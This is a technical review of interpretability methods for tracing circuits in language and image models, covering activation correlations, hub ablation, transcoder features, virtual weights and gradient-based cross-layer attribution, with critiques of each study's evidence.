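Q(γ) = (1/2m) × the sum of (Wᵢⱼ − γkᵢkⱼ/2m) over all pairs in the same community

Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between heads i and j, kᵢ is the total strength of head i's links, and 2m is the sum of these totals over all heads. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the link strength expected by chance, so a high score means heads in the same community have stronger links than expected. A larger γ favours smaller communities. Li and colleagues tried 16 values of γ from 0.5 to 2 and kept the division with the highest score. But for any division, Q falls as γ rises, so this rule favours low γ and large communities.

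They compare their results with four null models, which show what chance alone would produce:

- One scrambles the timing of each head's signal but preserves its frequencies.
- One rewires the graph at random while each head keeps its number of links.
- One shuffles the heads within each layer before recalculating connections from the weights.
- One keeps the communities fixed and shuffles the published roles of the heads.

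None of the four nulls represents heads that share an input but do not affect each other, so a result can exceed all four and still be due to common input.

### Heads that share weights

In Llama-3.1-8B, the 32 heads in each layer form groups of four. A head compares its queries with each token's key to determine how much that token's value contributes to the head's output. Each head computes its own queries, but the heads in a group share the weights for keys and values. Before collecting any data, Li and colleagues predicted that heads in the same group would correlate more strongly than other heads in the same layer. They recorded the heads' activity on about 50,000 tokens of varied text and found an average absolute correlation of 0.360 within groups and 0.176 between groups. When they shuffled the group labels, the difference was typically around 0.003, compared with 0.184 for the real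 groups.

Heads in the same group also tended to belong to the same community. On average, 79.5% of the heads in a group belonged to its most common community, compared with 68.5% after shuffling within layers. The shuffled figure is high partly because large communities contain several heads from most groups by chance.

Heads in the same layer that share weights correlate about twice as strongly as those that do not, which is good evidence that the correlations reflect something real about the model. It is also a clear example of common input, because heads in the same layer work in parallel and cannot affect one another at the same token. A researcher who treated correlations as connections would therefore place some of the strongest connections in this model between heads that are not connected.

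### The 26 heads of a known circuit

Li and colleagues also tested their communities against a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an older model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The circuit handles sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the next word should be "Anna". In 2023, Wang and colleagues published the circuit, having used interventions to identify 26 heads, which they sorted into seven roles. For example, some heads detect a repeated name, and others copy the correct name to the output.

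Li and colleagues recorded all 144 heads on 100,000 tokens of general text, divided the heads into communities, and compared these communities with the heads' published roles. Normalised mutual information measures how much a head's community reveals about its role, on a scale from 0 to 1. Purity is the share of heads that belong to the most common community for their role.

| Division of the heads | Normalised mutual information | Purity |
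|---|---|---|
| Communities from plain correlation | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Communities from partial correlation | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Same model with random weights | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Trained model, roles shuffled | about 0.17 | about 0.66 |

The comparison with random weights shows that the match comes from training and not just from the model's architecture. Shuffled roles give a better estimate of chance, because with only 26 heads and seven roles some agreement will occur by accident. The communities match the actual roles clearly better than the shuffled ones. Purity is less informative, since it would be 1 if every head belonged to a single community.

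But the test scores only the 26 heads already known to belong to the circuit. It measures whether they fall into groups that match their roles, and excludes the other 118 heads in those same communities. It therefore does not show that the method would pick out the 26 heads from all 144. A researcher without the published list would not know which communities to investigate or which of their members to discard.

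Depth may also explain the match. Heads in the same layer correlate strongly, and heads with the same role are usually in the same layer or nearby ones. In the published circuit, the four induction heads are in layers 5 and 6 and the eight backup name movers are in layers 9 to 11, counting from 0. Dividing the model into layers 0–3, 4–7 and 8–11, without recording any activity, gives a normalised mutual information of 0.57 and a purity of 0.88 with the same labels, both higher than the communities' scores. The permutation test cannot rule out this explanation because it shuffles roles across layers.

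### Comparing correlations with weights

If correlations mostly reflected direct connections, they would be strongest where the weights allow one head to affect another. Li and colleagues estimate how much an earlier head can affect a later one by multiplying the matrix for what the earlier head writes by the matrices for what the later head reads. They add up the sizes of the products for the later head's queries, keys and values, and use the total as their measure of structural connectivity. They then correlate this measure with functional connectivity over all pairs in which one head comes before the other.

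The match between weights and correlation is close to zero in all three models: −0.03 in GPT-2 Small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B. It is sometimes higher within a single third of the layers. In GPT-2 Small it is 0.20 in both the middle and last thirds. Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads, reaches 0.40 in the first third but falls to −0.07 in the last. Llama-3.1-8B goes from 0.173 in the first third to 0.104 in the middle and 0.011 in the last. The global figure also includes pairs that are far apart in depth, so it can be near zero even when a relation holds within each third. Even at the highest value, 0.40, the weights account for only 16% of the variation in correlation.

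A low match rules out using either measure as a substitute for the other, but it does not show which one is wrong. Structural connectivity here has a size but no sign, so it does not distinguish a head that increases another's activity from one that reduces it. It also measures what a connection could carry, and what the connection actually carries depends on the inputs. The graph also leaves out the MLP layers, the other main component of a transformer, through which one head can affect another.

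Li and colleagues describe their method as a source of hypotheses for later causal tests and acknowledge that they validated it on known structure. They did not ablate any heads or use the method to find a new circuit.

### Correlations within a single layer

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, use a separate graph for each text. They correlate the activations of one layer's hidden dimensions, which they call neurons, over the text's 256 to 1,024 tokens. They then train a probe, a small predictive model, to estimate the language model's perplexity on each text from these correlations. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token.

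They compared this probe with one that received activations instead, using about 10,000 texts per model and holding back a fifth of them for testing. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in perplexity that the probe accounts for on the held-back texts. The simpler probe is linear, and the other is a small neural network.

| Model | Activations, linear | Activations, network | Correlations, linear | Correlations, network |
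|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The middle layers gave the best predictions. The strongest 1% of correlations alone still gave an R² above 0.6. Correlations also predicted the year of an artwork and the location of a place named in a text better than activations did, though by a smaller margin. For location, the linear probe's R² in GPT-2 was 0.51 with activations and 0.57 with correlations.

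Zheng, Yuan and colleagues conclude that the pattern of correlations contains much richer information about performance than activations do. The correlations clearly contain a lot of information, but the comparison is uneven because a GPT-2 probe receives 768 numbers when it uses one activation per dimension, and 294,528 when it uses one correlation per pair of dimensions. Correlations also summarise how activity varies over a whole text, which an average activation cannot do. Both the correlations and the perplexity depend on the text, so the correlations can predict the perplexity without affecting it. For instance, repetitive text might produce both distinctive correlations and low perplexity.

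The main limitation for circuit tracing is that all the correlations are within one layer, so they cannot show how a concept passes between layers.

### Ablating hub neurons

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues then tested whether the best-connected neurons affect the model's performance. They averaged the graphs over many texts and ranked the neurons by degree, the total strength of their links. The top-ranked neurons are called hubs. In five Qwen2.5 models, they set the top 1% of neurons in a middle layer to zero at every token and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

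| Model size (parameters) | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 45.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 57.5% |
| 3 billion | 61.6% |
| 7 billion | 66.6% |
| 14 billion | 69.8% |

Zeroing a random 1% of neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Zeroing the neurons with the highest activations lowered it by at least 20%, but always by less than zeroing the hubs did.

The paper does not state whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the original score, but they make sense only as shares. Qwen's developers report MMLU scores of about 47% for the smallest of these models and 80% for the largest. A relative fall of 45.4% would leave the smallest at about 26%, and a relative fall of 69.8% would leave the largest at about 24%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On this reading, ablation reduced every model to about chance level, and the falls grow with model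 size only because the larger models started from higher scores.

The hubs are therefore essential to these models, at least in the sense that the models fail when the hubs' activations are set to zero. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also take this as causal evidence that the models use their pattern of correlations, but zeroing a neuron removes everything it does. Zeroing a neuron that carried essential information would do the same damage whether the neuron correlated with hundreds of others or with none. Zero may also be an unrealistic value for a hub.

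A better test would keep each hub's usual range of values but break its correlations, for example by shuffling its activations between tokens. This would still not fully isolate the correlations, because shuffling also scrambles what the hub encodes about each token.

Researchers also learn little about particular concepts from hubs. Of the 50 neurons with the highest average degree, nearly 40 were hubs in every text. A neuron that is a hub whether the text is about cars, law or chemistry does not mark any of these subjects. To find a concept, researchers need to compare texts that contain it with texts that do not.

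Zheng, Yuan and colleagues looked for such changes between academic subjects. They averaged the graphs for questions in each of ten subjects and found correlations above 0.9 between all the averages. The remaining differences were plausible, with mathematics, physics and engineering having correlations above 0.98 with one another but below 0.95 with law. A linear probe also identified a question's subject more accurately from its graph than from activations, by about 9% on average.

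They also report a "STEM neuron" in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Fixing its activation at values from −2 to 2 changed the answers to science and mathematics questions 3.57 times as much as the answers to social science questions. This suggests that the neuron has a specialised effect, but the evidence came from intervening on neurons one by one, not from the correlation graph. Picking the most striking neuron from such a search also tends to exaggerate its effect, so the ratio would need checking on new questions.

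### Fingerprints and parcels

Correlations can also reveal whether one model derives from another. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses independent component analysis, a method from brain imaging, to sort the units in a transformer layer into 64 networks of units that tend to be active together. It does this for two models given the same ten texts, averages the activity in each network, and finds the pair of networks, one from each model, whose activity has the highest rank correlation.

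Llama 2 and its chat version scored 0.95, while the chat version scored only 0.30 and 0.21 with two separately trained models that share its architecture. The method separates more distantly related models from unrelated ones less clearly. Two Qwen2.5 models of different sizes scored 0.46, not far above the 0.38 between a Qwen model and an unrelated Llama model. A high score shows that two models respond to text in similar ways, but not what either network computes or how its units affect one another.

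Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, group sparse autoencoder features into 270 "parcels" in Gemma2-2B, mainly by which inputs activate them. A parcel can contain features from several layers. They label each parcel by its apparent function, such as checking facts, and correlate the parcels' activity over the tokens of an answer. They then compare these correlations between truthful and false answers.

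In one dataset, a parcel labelled as checking truth correlated more strongly with one labelled as detecting affirmation when answers were truthful (p = 0.0087). There are 36,315 pairs of parcels, so if Sun and colleagues tested them all without correction, about 316 would reach that level by chance. Some of the other differences they report are far too large to have arisen this way. They acknowledge that correlation alone does not show that one parcel influences another, and they interpret the correlations alongside a separate map of connections based on weights.

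They also steer the model by adding or subtracting the features of chosen parcels. In Gemma2-2B, this raised the rate of correct refusals on a set of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%, so the parcels can affect the model's behaviour. But as with the hub neurons, the intervention changes the activity of the parcels themselves and does not test whether one parcel affects another that it correlates with.

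### What recordings alone can establish

Researchers can use recordings to identify units that may carry a concept, and can compare the trained network with a copy that has random weights to show that the correlation between those units comes from training. To show that an earlier unit passes the concept to a later one, they still need to make a causal assumption or intervene on the earlier unit while recording the later one.

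The interventions in these studies measure other effects, usually on the model's final accuracy or its answers. A direct test would be feasible even in a complete model. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Researchers could rank these pairs by correlation, ablate the earlier head in each, and count how often the later head's output changes in the highest-ranked pairs and in randomly chosen ones. If the two rates were similar, correlation would not help find connections between heads, even if it grouped heads with similar roles well.

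## Recording activity in learned features and combining it with weights

A correlation between two polysemantic neurons mixes everything they respond to. If one neuron responds to cars and legal terms and the other to cars and recipes, a researcher can't tell from the correlation alone how much of it comes from cars. Most researchers who trace circuits in language models therefore connect learned features, such as those of a sparse autoencoder, rather than neurons.

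### From neurons to features

A sparse autoencoder reads a layer's activations h and computes an activation for each of its features:

z = σ(Eh + b)

The function σ sets most of these activations to zero, and the autoencoder then rebuilds h as Dz + c. Each feature has an encoder direction (a row of E), which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction (a column of D), which it adds to the reconstruction when active.

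Sparse autoencoder features describe what a layer's activations contain, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder has the same form but reads the input to an MLP layer and predicts the MLP's output, so its features can replace the MLP's neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest one for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token. When it replaced all the model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts.

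Ameisen and colleagues found these features easier to interpret than neurons, even after they zeroed weak neuron activations. But Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features are close copies of a single neuron, with encoder and decoder directions that both closely match the neuron's. In their Gemma models, such features made up 58% to 83% of feature activity in late layers, depending on model size. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a feature's, though its weaker ones were not. Transcoders did clearly better on specific two-word phrases. The best-matching feature fired on the intended phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did.

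Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders from different random starting points and checked which features recurred. In their smallest dictionaries, with about 32,000 features, 78% of the recurring features matched a neuron. In the largest, with a million, only 48% did, so the remaining recurring features must reflect some other stable structure. Most features did not recur, so a connectivity graph built on them would change if someone retrained the transcoder.

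### Correlating features in adjacent layers

An early attempt to connect features across layers used recorded activity alone. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, took published sparse autoencoders for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 features in each of 12 layers. They recorded all the features on 10 million tokens and computed four measures for each of the more than six billion pairs in adjacent layers:

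- Pearson correlation, the ordinary correlation between the two activations.
- Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is.
- Sufficiency, how often the later feature is active when the earlier one is.
- Necessity, how often the earlier feature is active when the later one is.

For the last three, a feature counts as active if it reaches 20% of its maximum.

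Balcells and colleagues call a feature pass-through if its correlation with some feature in the next layer is at least 0.95. One chain of these features responds to words about panic and fear in every layer from 0 to 5. More than half of the features had no such partner in the neighbouring layer, and this share rose to 80% in later layers. Pass-through features probably correlate because the residual stream carries the same direction from one layer to the next. In that case, the earlier activity contributes to the later activity, but the network has not computed anything new from it.

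An experimenter set the threshold of 0.95 by looking at pairs of features with GPT-3.5's descriptions of what activates them, judging whether the two features meant the same thing, and adjusting the threshold accordingly. Some of the descriptions were wrong. GPT-3.5 described one feature as responding to padding and cushioning, but the feature actually responded to the words "pad" and "pads". Balcells and colleagues caught this error because the feature had a correlation of 0.99 with a differently described feature in the next layer.

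They also found groups of features that resemble logic gates. In one apparent AND gate, a layer 2 feature for Estonia was active almost only when two layer 1 features were, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Both necessity scores were at least 0.999. But an AND gate must also be active whenever both of its inputs are, and necessity does not measure this. If the two layer 1 features were active together on 500 tokens and the Estonia feature were active only on 100 of those, both necessity scores would be 1, yet the Estonia feature would be inactive on 400 tokens where an AND gate would be active. For the apparent OR gates, high sufficiency shows that the later feature is reliably active when either input is, but it could also be active on many tokens where neither input is. They could have used the same recordings to check both how often the apparent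 AND gates were inactive when both inputs were active and how often the apparent OR gates were active when neither input was.

Measuring correlations between sparse features also takes a lot of data. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of feature pairs were active together on ten or fewer of 10 million tokens. Balcells and colleagues repeated the Pearson calculation with 100 million tokens and found that the correlations changed by only 0.00019 on average. But most correlations are close to zero in both samples, so this average is weak evidence that the few strong ones are stable.

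As a causal check, they ablated the earlier feature in a sample of pairs and recorded the later one. The average effect rose with all four measures, but only weakly with the Pearson correlation. Ablating a feature that has a close duplicate could appear to have no effect, because the duplicate would still drive the later feature.

### Matching features by direction

If the residual stream carries a feature forward unchanged, we should be able to find its counterpart in another layer without recording activity. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) match features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each feature in the residual stream after a layer of Gemma 2 2B, they find the closest feature in the stream before that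 layer, in the MLP's output and in the attention output.

They infer a feature's origin from these three similarities. If the only close match is in the earlier stream, the layer probably carried the feature over. A close match only in the MLP or attention output suggests that the layer created the feature, and close matches in both places suggest that it modified an existing one. If no match is close, the method cannot determine the origin.

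Balcells and colleagues had tried cosine similarity and dropped it after unpromising early results, but Laptev and colleagues found that it agreed well with recorded activity. The similarities differed clearly between features active together with a match in the earlier stream and those active with a match in the MLP output. Laptev and colleagues also tested whether removing the matched feature from the activations switched off the later feature. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest.

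This experiment confirms that features persist, but its success partly follows from how the features are matched. If two features write in nearly the same direction, the later one usually reads a similar direction too, so subtracting that direction removes much of the later feature's input. The method is less useful for learning how features are computed. A feature that an MLP computes from two others can have a new direction, and matching it to the MLP's output would not show which earlier features the MLP used.

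The two studies also seem to disagree about how many features persist across layers. Laptev and colleagues report that most features in the last layers of Gemma 2 2B come from the layer before, whereas Balcells and colleagues found that most late features in GPT-2 Small had no close partner. The studies used different models and different criteria for matching features. Balcells and colleagues count each feature once and require a correlation of 0.95 over all tokens. Laptev and colleagues count features active on sampled tokens and require only that the matched feature be active on the same token.

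### Virtual weights

With transcoder features, researchers can compute how strongly one feature affects another directly, even if their directions are unrelated. Let dₛ(l) be the vector that feature s adds to the MLP output of layer l, and let eₜ be the encoder direction of a later feature t. Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight from s to t as

Vₛₜ = (sum of dₛ(l) over the layers from s up to t) · eₜ

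The dot product measures how much of what s writes lies along the direction that t reads. On any input, s contributes its activation times the virtual weight Vₛₜ to the total that determines whether t fires. This weight is the same for every input and covers only the direct path through the residual stream. It leaves out signals that attention heads carry between tokens, as well as effects that pass through other features.

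Superposition makes virtual weights difficult to interpret. The features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so almost every pair has a nonzero virtual weight, even when the two features are unrelated. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They ranked the virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games and found many unrelated features among the strongest connections.

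Ameisen and colleagues also sampled 1,000 features of the 18-layer model and examined all their connections on about 150 million tokens. Most of the smallest weights, and a significant proportion of the positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, joined features that were never active together in this sample. The researchers treat this as only suggestive evidence of interference, because a larger sample might include rare tokens on which some of these pairs are active together.

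### Weighting by co-activation

To reduce interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the two features are together. The first version, which they adopt from earlier work on transcoders, is expected residual attribution (ERA):

ERA = Vₛₜ × mean(aₛ · 1[aₜ > 0])

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the two features, the mean is over all tokens, and 1[aₜ > 0] is 1 when t is active and 0 otherwise. Weak activations are often polysemantic, so a second version, target-weighted ERA (TWERA), gives more weight to tokens on which t is strongly active:

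TWERA = Vₛₜ × mean(aₛaₜ) / mean(aₜ)

Suppose a feature for naming games is active on 10 of 1,000 tokens, with an activation of 4 on each, and three other features might contribute to its activation. A parliament feature has a large virtual weight to the games feature but is never active on those 10 tokens. A sports feature has an activation of 2 on all 10, and a feature for English text has an activation of 15 on all 1,000.

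| Earlier feature | Virtual weight | Activation when the game feature fires | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sports | 0.3 | 2 | 0.006 | 0.6 |
| English text | 0.05 | 15 | 0.0075 | 0.75 |

The parliament feature drops out despite having the largest weight, which is the purpose of the method. But the English feature now ranks first, even though its weight is the smallest. It contributes the most on those 10 tokens, but it contributes the same amount on the other 990, so it cannot explain why the game feature fires where it does. A correlation would not have this problem, because the covariance of anything with a constant is zero.

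Ameisen and colleagues saw a similar effect in their model. Ranking by TWERA made the game feature's connections much easier to interpret, but it also gave high scores to many extremely small virtual weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the scores depend on the dataset used to measure co-activation, which makes TWERA less appealing as a measure that should hold for every input.

ERA and TWERA can also miss inhibition. If the parliament feature's weight were −0.9, the two features might never fire together because the parliament feature keeps the game feature off. Both measures would then be zero, and the graph would omit an important connection.

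### Testing whether a weight helps

Knowing that two features are active together does not show whether the weight between them is useful. A more direct test is to remove the weight and see whether the model's predictions get worse. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) first tried this in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, using small artificial networks that had to fit, for example, 100 features into 20 dimensions. They compared scores that take little compute, including versions of ERA and TWERA, with the effect of removing each weight. The scores looked more promising when the researchers gave more credit for finding the weights that mattered most.

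In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then applied the test to a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with 4,096 transcoder features and computed all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights among tokens, positions, features and outputs.

They define a weight's helpfulness as the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it. Suppose a weight adds 1 to a token's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities), and the token ends up with a probability of 10%. If the token is wrong, removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.065 nats, the unit of loss. If the token is right, removing it raises the loss by about 0.935. The weight therefore helps on balance if the token is right more than about 6.5% of the time.

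Helpfulness takes a lot of compute for most weights, so Turner and colleagues also use a score that takes less, effectiveness, which estimates how much a weight changes the output probabilities. For a weight to a logit, effectiveness is the average over the data of half the squared change in the logit times p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. In the example it is 0.045 whether the token is right or wrong, so it measures the size of an effect but not whether the effect helps. If the token's probability were 0.01%, the same change in the logit would give an effectiveness of 0.00005.

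The model's strongest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model keep the probability of "utions" low. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead brings up plausible capital-letter continuations, such as the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE". Some large weights are helpful, however, such as the largest ones from a feature for Chinese text, which point to the beginnings of Chinese characters.

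Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the model's loss by only about 0.01 nats, from roughly 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss considerably more at the same level of pruning.

These results support part of the earlier guess about co-activation. Most virtual weights have almost no effect on real text, and activity helps to identify them. But activity does not separate helpful weights from harmful ones. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while those of moderate effectiveness were a mixture. For example, one feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, and its most harmful weights were about as effective as many of its helpful ones. Turner and colleagues did not compare ERA or TWERA with helpfulness directly in this model, but they found that effectiveness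 closely tracks a modified version of ERA, so co-activation weighting probably has the same limitation.

Inhibition mattered here too. One feature fires on line breaks in computer code, and some of the weights that help it most are negative ones that stop it from firing on other whitespace. The researchers could detect these because they calculated what the feature's activation would have been without each weight. ERA would largely miss them because it counts only tokens on which the feature fires.

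Removing interference did not leave a small circuit either. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, although many of these effects were tiny. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that a better choice of features would give a sparser graph.

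### Combining weights with activity

A virtual weight gives the direction and sign of a possible direct influence between two features, which a correlation cannot. Co-activation shows whether that influence ever operates on the inputs. Features can correlate because of common input without having a large virtual weight between them, and those that do have a large weight may not be active together. Requiring both a large weight and co-activation excludes many misleading pairs of each kind.

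Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, compared weights, co-activation and their combination in image transformers. To combine them, they multiplied each virtual weight by how often its two features are active together. For 50 ImageNet classes, they ablated the ten features with the highest combined scores by setting each to its mean, and measured classification accuracy. They repeated this with features chosen by weight alone, by co-activation alone and at random.

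| Model | No ablation | Random | Weight alone | Co-activation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Supervised transformer | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The combined score found the most important features in all three models. Ablating random features raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.06, so small differences in this table may be noise, including the 0.05 gap between the combined score and weight alone in DINO. The gaps in the other two models are much larger.

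Chen and colleagues also use weights and co-activation to look for shortcuts, where a classifier relies on something that merely tends to accompany an object. They look for features with a high weight to a class but low co-activation on images of that class, and find graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Both are plausible shortcuts that earlier work had also reported. But a large weight between features that are rarely active together is also a sign of interference, so they reduce such weights in their main graph. Telling the two apart would require further evidence, such as showing that adding graffiti to other images makes the model more likely to classify them as freight cars.

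Chen and colleagues' ablations, like those of the hub neurons, test the features rather than the connections between them. Turner and colleagues do remove individual connections, but they measure the effect on the model's loss, and only in a one-layer model.

A virtual weight also may not describe the original network, since it is computed from a transcoder that only approximates that network. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoder features without a matching neuron reproduced the MLP's response to small changes in its input less faithfully than those with one. Researchers can check a connection in the original network by ablating the earlier feature and recording the later one. Kendiukhov (2026) did this in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, using the kind of cell models in which *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized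 biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) had linked features by co-activation.

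## Cross-layer attribution: tracing a concept with activations and gradients

Unlike virtual weights, gradients depend on the input. Rajaram and colleagues used them to trace circuits in image networks with cross-layer attribution, which they presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. A researcher supplies a few dozen images of a concept, and the method returns a fixed number of units in each of several layers. It uses the network's own units, so it doesn't require training a sparse autoencoder.

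Many circuit studies of language models look for the components that account for most of a particular output. Rajaram and colleagues instead looked for the units that build an intermediate concept, whether or not the network has an output category for it. For example, a model that matches photographs to captions may well have units that detect writing, even though it has no output for "this picture contains writing".

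### The score

For a unit m in one layer and a unit n in the next, the score on a single image is

score(m, n) = |aₘ| × ∂‖zₙ‖ / ∂aₘ

Here aₘ is the activation of m, zₙ is the activation map of n, and ‖zₙ‖ is the square root of the sum of that map's squared values. The second factor is the gradient of ‖zₙ‖ with respect to aₘ. Rajaram and colleagues describe the activation as m's relevance and the gradient as the size of its effect. They average the score over all the concept images to get one number for each pair of units.

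Using the map's length gives more weight to positions where the later unit already responds strongly. If the map is 3 at one position, 4 at another and 0 everywhere else, its length is 5. A small increase at the first position raises the length by 3/5 of the increase, and a small increase at the second raises it by 4/5. The earlier unit also has a map, so each position has its own product. The published algorithm doesn't specify how to combine these products, though adding them would be the obvious choice.

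The absolute value makes no difference in InceptionV1, because ReLU activations are never negative. In a network with negative activations, it can give the score the wrong sign. For example, a source with an activation of −1 and a weight of 1 lowers the later unit's total by 1, but its score is +1.

Because it contains a gradient, the score measures influence rather than correlation. For example, the window unit would score 0 with the unit that copies the wheel unit, even though the two are highly correlated. But like ERA, the score can favour a unit that is equally active on every input, as the feature for English text was.

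The researcher supplies only images that contain the concept, such as a car, so the method doesn't compare them with images that lack it. The score therefore finds units that strongly drive the next layer when a car is present, but some of these units may have little to do with cars.

### A worked example

Suppose a ReLU unit has three sources, A, B and C, and a bias of 0. Its total input is (2 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 5) + (1 × −1) = 0.5, so its activation is 0.5. Because the total is positive, the gradient of the activation with respect to each source is that source's weight.

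| Source | Activation | Weight | Score | Effect of zeroing the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | falls by 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | falls by 0.5 |
| C | 1 | −1 | −1 | rises by 1 |

B has by far the largest weight, but it is barely active, so the score places it below A.

Activation times gradient is a first-order approximation that assumes the target responds linearly as the source falls to zero. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) analyses the same approximation for activation patching and defines its error as the true effect minus the estimate. The error is zero for B and C. For A, the estimate is a fall of 1, but the target falls by only 0.5 because the ReLU stops it at zero.

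A correction based on curvature at the current activation would not fix this error, because a ReLU has no curvature on either side of its bend. *When Attribution Patching Lies* bounds the higher-order terms only for responses that are smooth along the path of the change, which does not cover a ReLU that switches off partway.

The opposite error occurs when the target is already off. If C's activation were 2, the total would be −0.5, the target's activation would be 0, and all three scores would be 0. Zeroing C would still raise the target to 1.5. The score therefore misses an inhibitory unit that switches off its target, and ERA can miss it too. *AtP* (2024) describes a similar failure in language models. An attention head's weights on earlier tokens come from a function called softmax, which hardly responds to small changes when one token already receives nearly all the attention. The paper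 proposes recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

The effects of individual units also don't add up to their combined effect. Zeroing A and B together lowers the target by 0.5, the same as zeroing either alone, though their scores sum to 1.5. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that, in general, the change from blanking out an image patch contains first-order terms, higher-order terms for each feature and terms for interactions among features. Cross-layer attribution keeps only the first-order terms.

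In language models the approximation can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared gradient estimates with the measured effects of patching individual connections and found an R² of only 0.27, which shows that individual estimates are often wrong. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which the paper interprets as a sign that the estimates are about twice as large as they should be. But an R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, which would give a slope of about a half even if the estimates and the measured effects had equal spread. The slope therefore doesn't show that the estimates are generally too large.

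Those estimates concern the model's final output, many layers away. Cross-layer attribution spans only one layer at a time, so its errors should be smaller, but Rajaram and colleagues don't report how well their scores match the change in the next layer when a unit is zeroed.

### Inhibitory connections

Because the method selects the highest scores, C ranks last in the example even though zeroing it has the largest effect. This would matter in InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues found two parallel pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for those facing right, that inhibit each other over several layers. A method that selects only positive influences could find the units in both pathways but would miss the inhibitory connections that keep them distinct.

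Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, had already used a similar score but took the absolute value of the whole product, so strong inhibitory connections also rank high. In the example, A and C would tie for first. They chose one target unit and scored every earlier connection by its effect on that target, regardless of how many layers separated them. They then kept only the top-scoring connections and checked whether the target still responded to 2,000 images as before.

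They did this for 60 units in each of several networks, including Inception. For circuits of the same size, choosing connections by gradient score typically preserved a unit's responses better than choosing them by weight size. For one AlexNet unit, a circuit of 13 out of 12,864 connections produced responses that correlated highly with the originals. This is good evidence that activations and gradients together contain information about a circuit that weights alone do not.

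Another of their examples shows why attribution should include inhibition. An AlexNet unit that detects circles responds positively to arcs and negatively to right-angled corners, and Hamblin and colleagues isolated separate circuits for these negative responses. Without the negative responses, the unit might respond to squares as well as circles.

The method could also separate the meanings of a polysemantic unit that responded to both terrier faces and metal cylinders. A circuit traced from terrier images preserved the response to terriers at circuit sizes where the response to cylinders had degraded, and the reverse held for a circuit traced from cylinder images. The two circuits shared most of their connections in the first layer and diverged afterwards. Splitting the images at random, so that each half contained both subjects, produced two nearly identical circuits. The choice of images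 therefore determined which meaning the circuit captured, and cross-layer attribution relies on the same principle.

### Choosing the units

With the average scores in hand, Rajaram and colleagues select k units in each layer as follows:

1. In the first layer, take the k units with the highest total score to the whole of the next layer.
2. In each later layer, take the k units with the highest total score from the units already selected in the layer before.
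3. Sweep backwards through the layers, selecting again in each one the k units with the highest total score to the selected units in the next layer.
4. Sweep forwards, selecting the k units with the highest total score from the selected units in the previous layer.
5. Repeat the two sweeps until the selection stops changing.

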